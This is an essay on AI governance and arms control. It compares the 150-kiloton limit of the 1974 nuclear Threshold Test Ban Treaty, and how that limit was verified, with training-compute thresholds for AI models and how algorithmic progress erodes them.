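# Nuclear yield limits and AI training-compute thresholds under algorithmic progress

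## What a numerical limit measures: explosive yield and training compute

A numerical limit on a dangerous technology can cap either the technology's effect or an input used to produce that effect. The United States and the Soviet Union capped an effect in 1974, when they signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. Laws and draft treaties on artificial intelligence mostly count an input, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) a computer performs to train a model. A typical figure is 10^26.

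Both limits are numerical, but 150 kilotons is the size of the explosion itself, whereas the 10^26 operations are counted during a model's training. The model's abilities also depend on how well its developer used that computation. Developers keep getting better at using it, so a count that identified the strongest models in one year may describe ordinary ones a few years later.

### Yield

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases. By convention, one ton of TNT stands for 4.184 billion joules, so 150 kilotons (150,000 tons) is about 6.3 × 10^14 joules, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). A crude bomb with a lot of plutonium and a refined one with very little have the same yield if they release the same energy, so a better design does not change the size of the explosion that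 a yield limit allows.

If the negotiators had capped the plutonium in each device instead of its yield, the permitted explosions would have grown under the same treaty text as designers learned to get more energy out of each kilogram. A limit on training compute is more like that plutonium cap than like the actual yield limit.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. To train a language model, software first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then predicts each next token, and an algorithm works backward from the error to calculate how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction slightly. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

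Each multiplication or addition during a training run is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the run is its training compute. Chip makers instead quote operations per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations.

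Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The usual shortcut comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backward from the error costs about twice as much, so another four. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

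C ≈ 6 × N × D

In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 1,300 times as large.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N must be the number of parameters used per token. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to relate tokens to one another across a long text. Kaplan and colleagues judged this computation small as long as the model's internal width exceeds about a twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once.

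A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. If each chip ran at half its peak of 300 trillion operations per second, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. Because the thresholds under discussion are mostly a factor of ten or more apart, an error of that size matters only to a developer very close to a threshold.

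The end of a run is harder to define, because developers refine the model in further stages after the main one, pre-training. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to total compute (a figure from 2024, before developers used much more compute in the later stages). Yet they also report that such refinements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They therefore suggest accounting for refinement when setting the threshold, and perhaps leaving a margin for methods not yet invented.

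### Event caps, filters and prohibitions

A ceiling on the size of one nuclear test or one training run is an event cap, which does not limit the number of tests or runs. Two 150-kiloton tests a month apart do not produce a 300-kiloton explosion, though the designers may learn from both. Training runs are easier to combine. A developer can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation, or use hundreds of small runs to work out how to make the next large one more efficient.

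Limits also differ in what happens when they are exceeded, and much of the argument about compute thresholds is confused because people have different consequences in mind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such a threshold is a filter that selects models for a closer look without forbidding any of them, whereas a prohibition cap forbids the training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes the same distinction, between "regulated" and "strict" thresholds, in a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three of the proposals give both kinds of threshold for total training compute, and in each the regulated threshold is a hundred times lower than the strict one.

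Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as filters. Because compute is a crude measure, they argue, crossing a threshold should trigger inexpensive and reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should determine any further duties. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold then spends some time and money on these steps. Such a filter may need to catch only the strongest models at any given time. As long as the largest training runs produce those models, the threshold can stay where it is, and there are even reasons to raise it. Better methods and cheaper chips let start-ups and academic groups cross an old threshold, and regulators end up spreading their attention over many models that are far from the strongest.

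A prohibition cap is harder to get right because it must keep a fixed danger out of reach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two conditions for a cap to work: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model developers can train below the cap must remain non-dangerous. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or become either kind of model after modification. Once a developer could train such a model below the cap, the cap must be lowered.

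A prohibition cap also has no second stage to catch a mistake, whereas a model that a filter misses can often be caught later. If the cap is too high for a year, the failure may be permanent. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, Barnett notes, but the finished model runs on a few, and a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at coping with a given capability, in which case either kind of threshold could fall more slowly than methods improve, or not fall at all. Such adaptation seems more plausible for automated phishing than for the models Barnett has in mind.

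### Three tests

Three questions help in judging any numerical limit, whether it counts kilotons or FLOP:

1. Does the number track the harm?
2. Can outsiders measure it?
3. Does its meaning last?

**Tracking the harm.** Yield tracks the harm a nuclear weapon can do fairly well, since the energy of the blast is a large part of what makes the weapon destructive. But a test limit exists mostly to restrain the weapons developed through testing, and the size of a test is only a partial guide to what its designers learn from it.

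Training compute is several steps further from the harm. Compute correlates with a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Heim and Koessler describe this chain and conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", because none of the links is tight. The link from compute to loss is the best established. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a pattern that held across eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. A regulator can use this pattern to predict that bigger runs will give better predictors of text, but not to predict when a model will be able to help design a pathogen, and some abilities seem to appear abruptly. Whether an ability does damage also depends on who wants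 to misuse it and how good the defences are.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the function a threshold serves. This is a fair defence of thresholds used as filters, which need only a rough correlation with risk because later tests handle the harder judgements. It is a much weaker defence of a prohibition cap, under which compute alone determines whether a training run is allowed. Some supporters of prohibition acknowledge this weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a "pause button" on AI development, describes compute as an indirect proxy but still prefers it to tests of a model's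 abilities, which it says cannot cover every risk the model might pose.

**Measurement by outsiders.** Foreign seismometers pick up the shaking from an underground explosion. A training run sends out no comparable signal, but outsiders can look for the data center or ask for records. Heim and Koessler emphasize records, because a company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers also plan large runs carefully, so they know the approximate total before they start. A prohibition almost has to rely on that advance estimate, because a model's abilities can't be tested until it is at least partly trained.

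The building is a useful clue only above a certain size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while 100 such chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling units. If the chips achieve half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s need almost eight months to perform 10^26 operations, and the 100 in the container perform 10^24 in the same time. Lowering a cap to keep up with better methods therefore makes it harder to enforce, because a cap of 10^24 requires finding containers, whereas the facilities needed to reach 10^26 in that time are visible from orbit.

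A FLOP is as stable a unit as a joule, since an addition is the same operation now as it was in 1974. The capability that a given number of FLOPs produces does change, and it is easy to confuse this with the falling price of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from each operation. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP but don't change the resulting model. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that lower the training compute needed for a given capability, changes what a run of that size produces.

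Heim and Koessler point out that this is ordinary progress, not a way to evade the rules. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. This discourages deliberate evasion, which counts in favour of compute as a measure. But it does little to protect a prohibition cap, which algorithmic progress can undo even if every developer is honest.

Researchers often combine the two sources of improvement into a single quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. It equals the compute a developer would have needed to match the model using the methods available at that date. If new methods need half as many operations as the old ones to get the same result, each operation counts as two.

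*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the gain by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need for the same performance. It lets this ratio vary with the size of the training run, because some innovations help large runs more than small ones. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, notes that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at reaching new ones, and that effective compute combines the two. A cap meant to prohibit a known danger fails when that danger can be produced with less compute than the cap allows, while a filter meant to catch the strongest models is more vulnerable to new abilities that appear in runs below its threshold. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a helpful simplification, one that major AI companies also use in their planning.

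A limit written in effective compute would use a conversion factor to adjust for algorithmic progress, but that factor is hard to measure. It depends on the chosen measure of performance, the developer cannot know it reliably before training, and checking it may require details of methods that companies keep secret. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using effective compute and thought it better suited, for now, to companies' internal safety policies.

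## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests: how it was measured and what it restrained

A limit on yield does not need to be adjusted as weapon designs improve, but foreign monitors cannot measure yield directly. They calculate it from ground shaking, using a conversion factor that depends on the rock beneath the test site. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this calculation for more than a decade, which helped keep their Threshold Test Ban Treaty out of force until 1990.

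### How the negotiators arrived at 150

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they moved their tests underground. By 1974 the Soviet Union wanted to end underground tests too. The United States resisted, partly because it doubted that a complete ban could be verified and partly because it wanted to keep checking that its weapons worked. In March 1974 the two foreign ministers compromised on a ban on explosions above a certain yield, but did not yet set the limit.

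Edward Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes the negotiations, in which he was deputy head of the American delegation. The delegation flew to Moscow in May 1974 expecting a few days of technical talks and stayed for five weeks. The Americans wanted a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, with the diplomats favouring a lower number and the Defense Department a higher one. The Soviet team preferred a complete ban and revealed little. Another consideration was that large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas. The negotiators left the final figure to the summit, where Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev settled on 150 kilotons and signed the treaty on 3 July. The number was a political compromise, and nothing in Ifft's account suggests that bombs behave differently above it.

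The limit applied only from 31 March 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to finish their larger tests. Neither had ratified the treaty by then, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit.

### Peaceful explosions and accidental breaches

The treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for engineering. The Soviet Union was using nuclear charges to excavate, put out oil-well fires and survey deep rock, and it was considering a canal that would divert north-flowing water toward Central Asia. Weapon designers could learn something from such charges, so a simple exemption would have undermined the limit.

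The negotiators dealt with the problem in a second agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976, which set the same 150-kiloton limit on any single explosion. A project could also fire a group of charges totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no charge exceeded 150. On-site inspectors would check the individual charges, because their signals run together at a distance.

Nobody could tell from outside whether an explosion was meant for digging or for weapons research, so the two treaties classified explosions by location. Each country declared its test sites, and any nuclear explosion inside them counted as a weapons test, while any elsewhere counted as peaceful. According to Ifft, the countries never really used the second treaty, because both had lost interest in large engineering explosions by the time it was ready. The group limit is still of interest because it capped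 total yield in addition to the cap on each explosion, though it covered only charges fired together. Neither treaty limited how many tests or group explosions a country could conduct in a year.

A test can also exceed a limit by accident. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, and even after a test the most accurate method of measuring it, chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, leaves an uncertainty of about 10%. The two governments therefore reached an oral understanding that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. In a 1976 memorandum, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, instructed the American ambassador to confirm the understanding but not to say how large a slight breach could be. The memorandum also allowed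 American tests with design yields up to the full 150 kilotons. If yields fall above and below predictions equally often, about half of the devices designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit.

### From a seismogram to a yield

The Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, which advised the US Congress on technical matters, explained in a 1988 study how American analysts estimated Soviet yields. They worked mainly from P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, recorded more than 2,000 kilometres away. The calculation runs as follows:

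1. At each station, an analyst measures the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, A, in nanometres, and the duration of one cycle of the wave, T, in seconds. The magnitude is m = log₁₀(A/T) + B, where B corrects for the distance to the explosion. One extra unit of magnitude means ten times the ground motion.
2. The analyst averages the results of many stations. Readings from individual stations typically scatter by 0.3 to 0.4 units, because the rock beneath some of them amplifies the waves. Correcting for each station's local rock cuts the scatter to between 0.1 and 0.15.
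3. A formula fitted to explosions of known yield converts the average magnitude into kilotons: m = a + b × log₁₀(Y), where Y is the yield.

The constants a and b differ between test sites. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the formulas that other seismologists had derived for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and for the American site in Nevada:

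Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y)

Suppose the Soviet Union conducts a lawful test of 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082. An American analyst who uses the Nevada formula solves 6.082 = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y). This gives log₁₀(Y) = 2.669 and an apparent yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. A Soviet test would look like 150 kilotons on the Nevada formula if its real yield were about 44 kilotons.

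This happens because the mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves passing through it, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets them through. Seismologists could detect this difference without visiting Kazakhstan by comparing P-waves with waves that travel along the surface and mostly bypass the hot region. When explosions at the two sites produced equally strong surface waves, the P-waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker.

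Early American formulas assumed that explosions in granite behaved the same way everywhere. The government later subtracted a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes and increased that correction several times as scientific panels recommended. The constants it used were secret, and the two formulas above date from 1992 and 1981, so 467 kilotons illustrates the problem and is not an official estimate. Small disagreements about the correction mattered because b is less than one, which means that converting magnitudes back to kilotons magnifies any error. At Semipalatinsk, a difference of 0.1 magnitude units changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.75), or about 1.36, enough to turn 150 kilotons into 204.

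### The accusations of cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Several tests at Semipalatinsk had registered much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, but tests there that complied with the limit would have done so too.

OTA published yield estimates for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986. A group led by Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist who had been in the 1974 delegation, made the estimates. With a bias correction of 0.35, P-waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Adding surface-wave data where Sykes had it lowered the average to 150. A smaller correction put about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests above the limit, but the same method put roughly as many American tests above it.

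If a country tests right up to the 150-kiloton limit, measurement error alone will put about half of the estimated yields slightly above it. Officials commonly described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. With that accuracy, a 150-kiloton test could easily be estimated at 250 kilotons.

The critics also noted that the largest explosions at the Kazakh site grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. They argued that if the earlier ones had been at the limit, the later ones must have exceeded it. OTA listed other possible explanations. The Soviet Union might have moved its high-yield tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site, and the tests had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons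 laboratory, found that the Soviet tests were consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons.

This evidence makes systematic large-scale cheating unlikely, though it cannot show that every test stayed within the limit. Ifft wrote almost two decades after the Cold War that it was still unknown whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and unclear how often the United States had done so accidentally. British seismologists had estimated lower Soviet yields all along because they accounted better for the difference in rock, and American officials eventually accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

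The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields and locations of earlier tests, and details of the local rock, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the two sides would exchange this information only once the treaty was ratified, and it remained unratified partly because of the accusations of cheating. For years, both countries observed the limit without the information they had agreed was essential to checking it.

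### Measuring a yield at the test site

In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on nuclear testing step by step if Mikhail Gorbachev would first help to fix verification. Gorbachev accepted, and the new talks centred on CORRTEX, an American method that measures the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion.

A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave through the surrounding rock. To measure the shock's speed, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lower an electrical cable into it. The advancing shock crushes the cable and short-circuits it at the shallowest point the shock has reached, so the intact part gets shorter as the shock expands. Equipment on the surface records the intact length at fixed intervals, which gives the speed. A model of the local rock then converts the speed into a yield. In granite, even the shock from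 a 150-kiloton explosion slows nearly to the speed of an ordinary wave within about a hundredth of a second.

The two countries tried out their methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. For the first time, the Americans had both a seismic magnitude and their own on-site yield measurement for the same Soviet explosion. The results broadly confirmed the bias that seismologists had estimated from thousands of kilometres away. They also helped estimate the yields of earlier tests, since analysts can apply a better formula to past records from the same site.

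OTA doubted that CORRTEX was needed for every large test. CORRTEX's claimed accuracy was a factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons, so an estimate of 150 kilotons meant a range of roughly 115 to 195. Seismologists already did as well in Nevada by combining three kinds of seismic measurement. P-waves alone gave a factor of 1.45 and the other two did worse, but the random errors of the three were independent and partly cancelled out. At Semipalatinsk the same combination would give a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 before calibration and about 1.3 afterwards. OTA argued that a few CORRTEX measurements could calibrate the site, after which foreign crews would not need to attend each test.

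OTA also distinguished random error from bias. A country that wants to cheat cannot exploit random error, because nobody knows in advance whether a particular test will read high or low, and each additional violation raises the chance that one will be obvious. It can exploit a bias that the other side has not noticed. Calibration removes most of that opportunity, and it stays valid because the rock does not change. Anyone estimating AI capability from training compute would have to recalibrate each time methods improved.

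The final agreement of 1990 gave the monitoring country more access than OTA thought necessary. The main provisions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, were seismic monitoring and on-site yield measurement for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and inspections for those above 35. Each side could also take readings from three seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the Soviet side measured two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never measured a Soviet test under the new rules, because Gorbachev had suspended testing in 1991.

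### What the limit did and did not restrain

People who contrast this treaty with AI thresholds often say that its number stayed meaningful. This is true of the unit, apart from a small ambiguity. Only energy released promptly counts toward the yield and, according to OTA, the two countries had no agreed definition of "prompt". The resulting differences were slight compared with the measurement errors.

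The limit also ended very large tests. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). His American total of at least 13 includes a 1971 explosion of just under five megatons in Alaska. Nuttli (1988), in *Lg magnitudes and yield estimates for underground Novaya Zemlya nuclear explosions*, estimated the size of 30 Soviet tests in the Arctic from Lg waves, which are less sensitive to the hot mantle than P-waves are. The estimated yields ranged up to 4,900 kilotons, but the largest after April 1976 was about 145. Nuttli had to assume that the relation between wave and yield in Nevada also held in the Arctic, but even a large error in that assumption would not explain such a drop.

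It is less clear how much the two militaries gave up. Ifft notes that multimegaton tests no longer seemed necessary by 1974, and both countries kept developing new types of warhead under the limit. In a thermonuclear weapon, the first stage, a small fission explosion, ignites a second stage that supplies most of the energy. Designers could test the first stage fully and the second in a reduced form, then calculate how the complete weapon would perform. The American W88 submarine warhead, which went into production in the late 1980s, has an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons, more than three times the treaty's test limit.

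More accurate missiles also changed the military value of a kiloton. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead that lands half as far from a hardened target, such as a missile silo, needs only an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. A 150-kiloton warhead exploding 200 metres from the target does about as much damage as a 1,200-kiloton warhead at 400 metres. Missiles became much more accurate during the life of the treaty, so a warhead small enough to test at full yield could do damage that had once required a megaton.

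Computation changed the value of nuclear tests. Designers use data from past explosions to build and check computer models of a weapon, and a good model reduces the need for another explosion. When new American tests were under discussion in 2025, Stephen Losey's Defense News article *Experts* (2025) reported specialists' view that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Their concern suggests that tests matter for the knowledge they produce as well as the size of the explosions. Laboratory experiments are also taking over part of the work. A Wall Street Journal report reprinted as nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026) describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. One purpose of such facilities is to check new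 designs without explosive tests.

Progress in methods therefore eroded the nuclear limit too, in the sense that designers could get more military value out of a 150-kiloton test. But the effect was less direct than in AI training, where a run produces the finished model. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves its designers with data that they still have to turn into weapons.

### Lower limits and muffled explosions

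Since 150 kilotons left so much room for new weapons, supporters of arms control pressed for a lower number or none at all. The practical obstacle was detection. OTA assessed in 1988 what seismic monitoring could achieve in the Soviet Union:

| Yield | What monitors could do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Identify tests with high confidence, with no credible way for the tester to hide them | Stations outside the country, though stations inside would improve yield estimates |
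| Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons | Police a limit of about 5 kilotons, in most experts' view; opinions ranged from 1 to 10 | A network inside the country, rules for large chemical explosions, and restrictions on places suited to hiding a test |
| Below 1–2 kilotons | Detect many explosions, with no consensus that they could identify all hidden ones | Further research and practical experience inside the country |
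| Zero | Never be certain about the very smallest explosions | A political judgement that the benefits of a ban outweigh any tests it misses |

The difficulty below 10 kilotons came mostly from a trick called decoupling, which the United States had raised in test-ban talks in 1959. The tester sets off the bomb in a large underground cavity, so the pressure spreads over a wide area of wall. If the cavity is big enough, the rock flexes without breaking and passes on a much weaker seismic signal, as little as one-seventieth of the usual strength at low frequencies.

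By the Semipalatinsk formula, an ordinary 5-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.0. Muffling that reduces the seismic signal seventyfold lowers the magnitude by log₁₀(70), or 1.85 units, to 3.1. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), about 60,000 earthquakes and probably a few hundred chemical explosions reach magnitude 3 or more each year. Monitors might well detect the muffled test but not recognize it as nuclear.

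OTA considered it infeasible to secretly build a cavity large and strong enough to fully decouple a 10-kiloton test. Salt deposits are the best sites for smaller tests, and granite would also work below 1 or 2 kilotons. Decoupling does not reduce the radioactivity, however, and a decoupled test of 1 to 5 kilotons could leak a detectable amount, according to the Academy. A tester would also have to hide the digging from satellites. The lowest limit people considered verifiable depended on how determined they thought the Soviet Union was to cheat and what restrictions they thought it might accept.

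Some experts therefore favoured lowering the limit in stages. A treaty could start with a 10-kiloton limit while setting up a network capable of monitoring tests of 1 or 2 kilotons, then lower the limit once the network was shown to work. The limit would have fallen only as detection improved, whereas the thresholds now proposed for AI training must fall as training methods improve, even if detection does not.

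### The step to zero

Governments never adopted the intermediate limits. Jimmy Carter had already tried for a complete ban in the late 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* attributes his failure partly to strong opposition within his own administration, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any remaining chance of a ban. A protest movement in Kazakhstan later pressed Moscow to close the Semipalatinsk site and announce a one-year halt to testing in October 1991 (Arms Control Association, 2025). The US Congress responded with its own moratorium, which Bill Clinton extended, and multilateral negotiations followed.

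The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its yield. Countries negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus and could not reach one. Supporters then took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes.

A limit of zero removes the old argument about converting seismic magnitudes into kilotons. An explosion of 1 kiloton violates the treaty just as one of 100 does, so monitors only have to show that it was nuclear. That becomes hard when the explosion is very small. The National Academy of Sciences reported that the treaty's seismic network, planned for explosions of about 1 kiloton, would detect ordinary tests of 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa. Some tests could still go undetected.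 India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, and no station recorded them, although one had recorded India's larger test two days earlier at more than a thousand times the background noise. Any signal from the later tests must have been at least 500 times weaker than the signal from the larger test.

Countries still chose a limit of zero, accepting some uncertainty about very small tests in return for a simple rule. They provided for on-site inspections to settle suspicious cases, but these are unavailable because the treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, according to another Congressional Research Service report. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 states have signed the treaty, but nine whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

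### Disputes over very small tests

The current disputes concern explosions hundreds of times smaller than the 1974 limit. In the autumn of 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others thought it concerned missiles. Later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the matter.

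In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It has made similar accusations against Russia. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, says that no one has independently confirmed these claims and that the seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* quotes Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, as saying that the network can identify explosions consistent with a nuclear test at about 500 tonnes and above. He said that two disputed events were far below that level, so the data on such events may stay inconclusive. His figure is higher than the Academy's 30 to 60 tons because a station can detect a tremor that is too weak for analysts to identify its cause.

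Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues that explosions in this gap could matter a great deal. He quotes C. Paul Robinson, the former head of Sandia National Laboratories, who led the American team that negotiated the 1990 verification rules. Robinson warned the Senate that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it alone kept strictly to zero. Schneider also cites a claim that tests of up to 500 tons would let designers study the ignition of boost gas, the hydrogen isotopes that increase the power of a weapon's first stage. If this is correct, yield is a poor guide to what designers learn, because they may learn a lot from even the smallest tests.

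The Arms Control Association accepts that very small explosions could escape detection but, unlike Schneider, opposes resuming American tests because they would probably set off tests by others. It wants the nuclear powers to allow technical checks at one another's former test sites. The strength of Schneider's case for resuming tests depends on whether anyone else is testing, which the public seismic evidence cannot show. Site visits would address that question directly, which new American tests would not do.

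There are some efforts to make nuclear testing easier to verify. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. A few days earlier, the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The explosion imitated a muffled test of the kind that China is accused of conducting, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised the inspections that the 1996 treaty would allow in an exercise in Namibia (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*,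 2026).

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty remains in force until a complete ban replaces it. If the United States or Russia resumed explosive testing before then, the treaty's limit and inspection rules would again apply to them. China is not a party to the treaty.

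## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Training methods keep changing, unlike the rock under a nuclear test site, and the speed of that change determines how long a compute threshold corresponds to the same capability. Researchers usually express this speed as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, but their estimates differ widely. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. To keep pace, a government would have to cut a prohibition cap tenfold about every two years at the low end and almost twice a year at the high end.

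### The erosion formula

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C operations now will, after t years, need

C / g^t

The compute falls tenfold when g^t = 10, which takes 1 / log₁₀(g) years. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today:

| g | Time to halve | Time to fall to 10^25 | Time to fall to 10^24 | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
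| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10^23 |
| 60 | 2 months | 6.7 months | 13.5 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The 10^24 column matters for enforcement because a training run of that size needs only a shipping container of chips. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years at g = 3, or just over one year at g = 60.

A cap fixed at 10^26 operations lets developers train more capable models each year. If g = 3, a run at the cap after two years produces a model as capable as one that would have taken 9 × 10^26 operations at the start. If g = 10, the equivalent is 10^28 operations.

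The bottom right entry in the table, 4.6 × 10^20 operations, is hard to believe. A single A100, a chip from 2020, could perform that many in about two and a half weeks, so the entry implies that three years of better methods will put the capabilities of today's largest training runs within reach of one such chip. A rate measured over a year or two may not last three years. The formula also assumes that g is the same for every capability and every size of run, which is probably false.

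### The early estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured progress in image recognition by the training compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, developers could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute. Over seven years, that works out to a g of about 1.7.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) was the first large study of its subject. It uses data on 103 transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and 127 older designs, mostly recurrent networks that read text one token at a time. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens and date. They estimated from it that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold each year, or some 20,000-fold over nine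 years.

They also estimated how much of this progress came from the transformer, by comparing the predicted losses of a transformer and an older network with the same parameter count and data. Switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. Since log(7) / log(20,000) is about 0.2, the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the progress, or nearly two years' worth.

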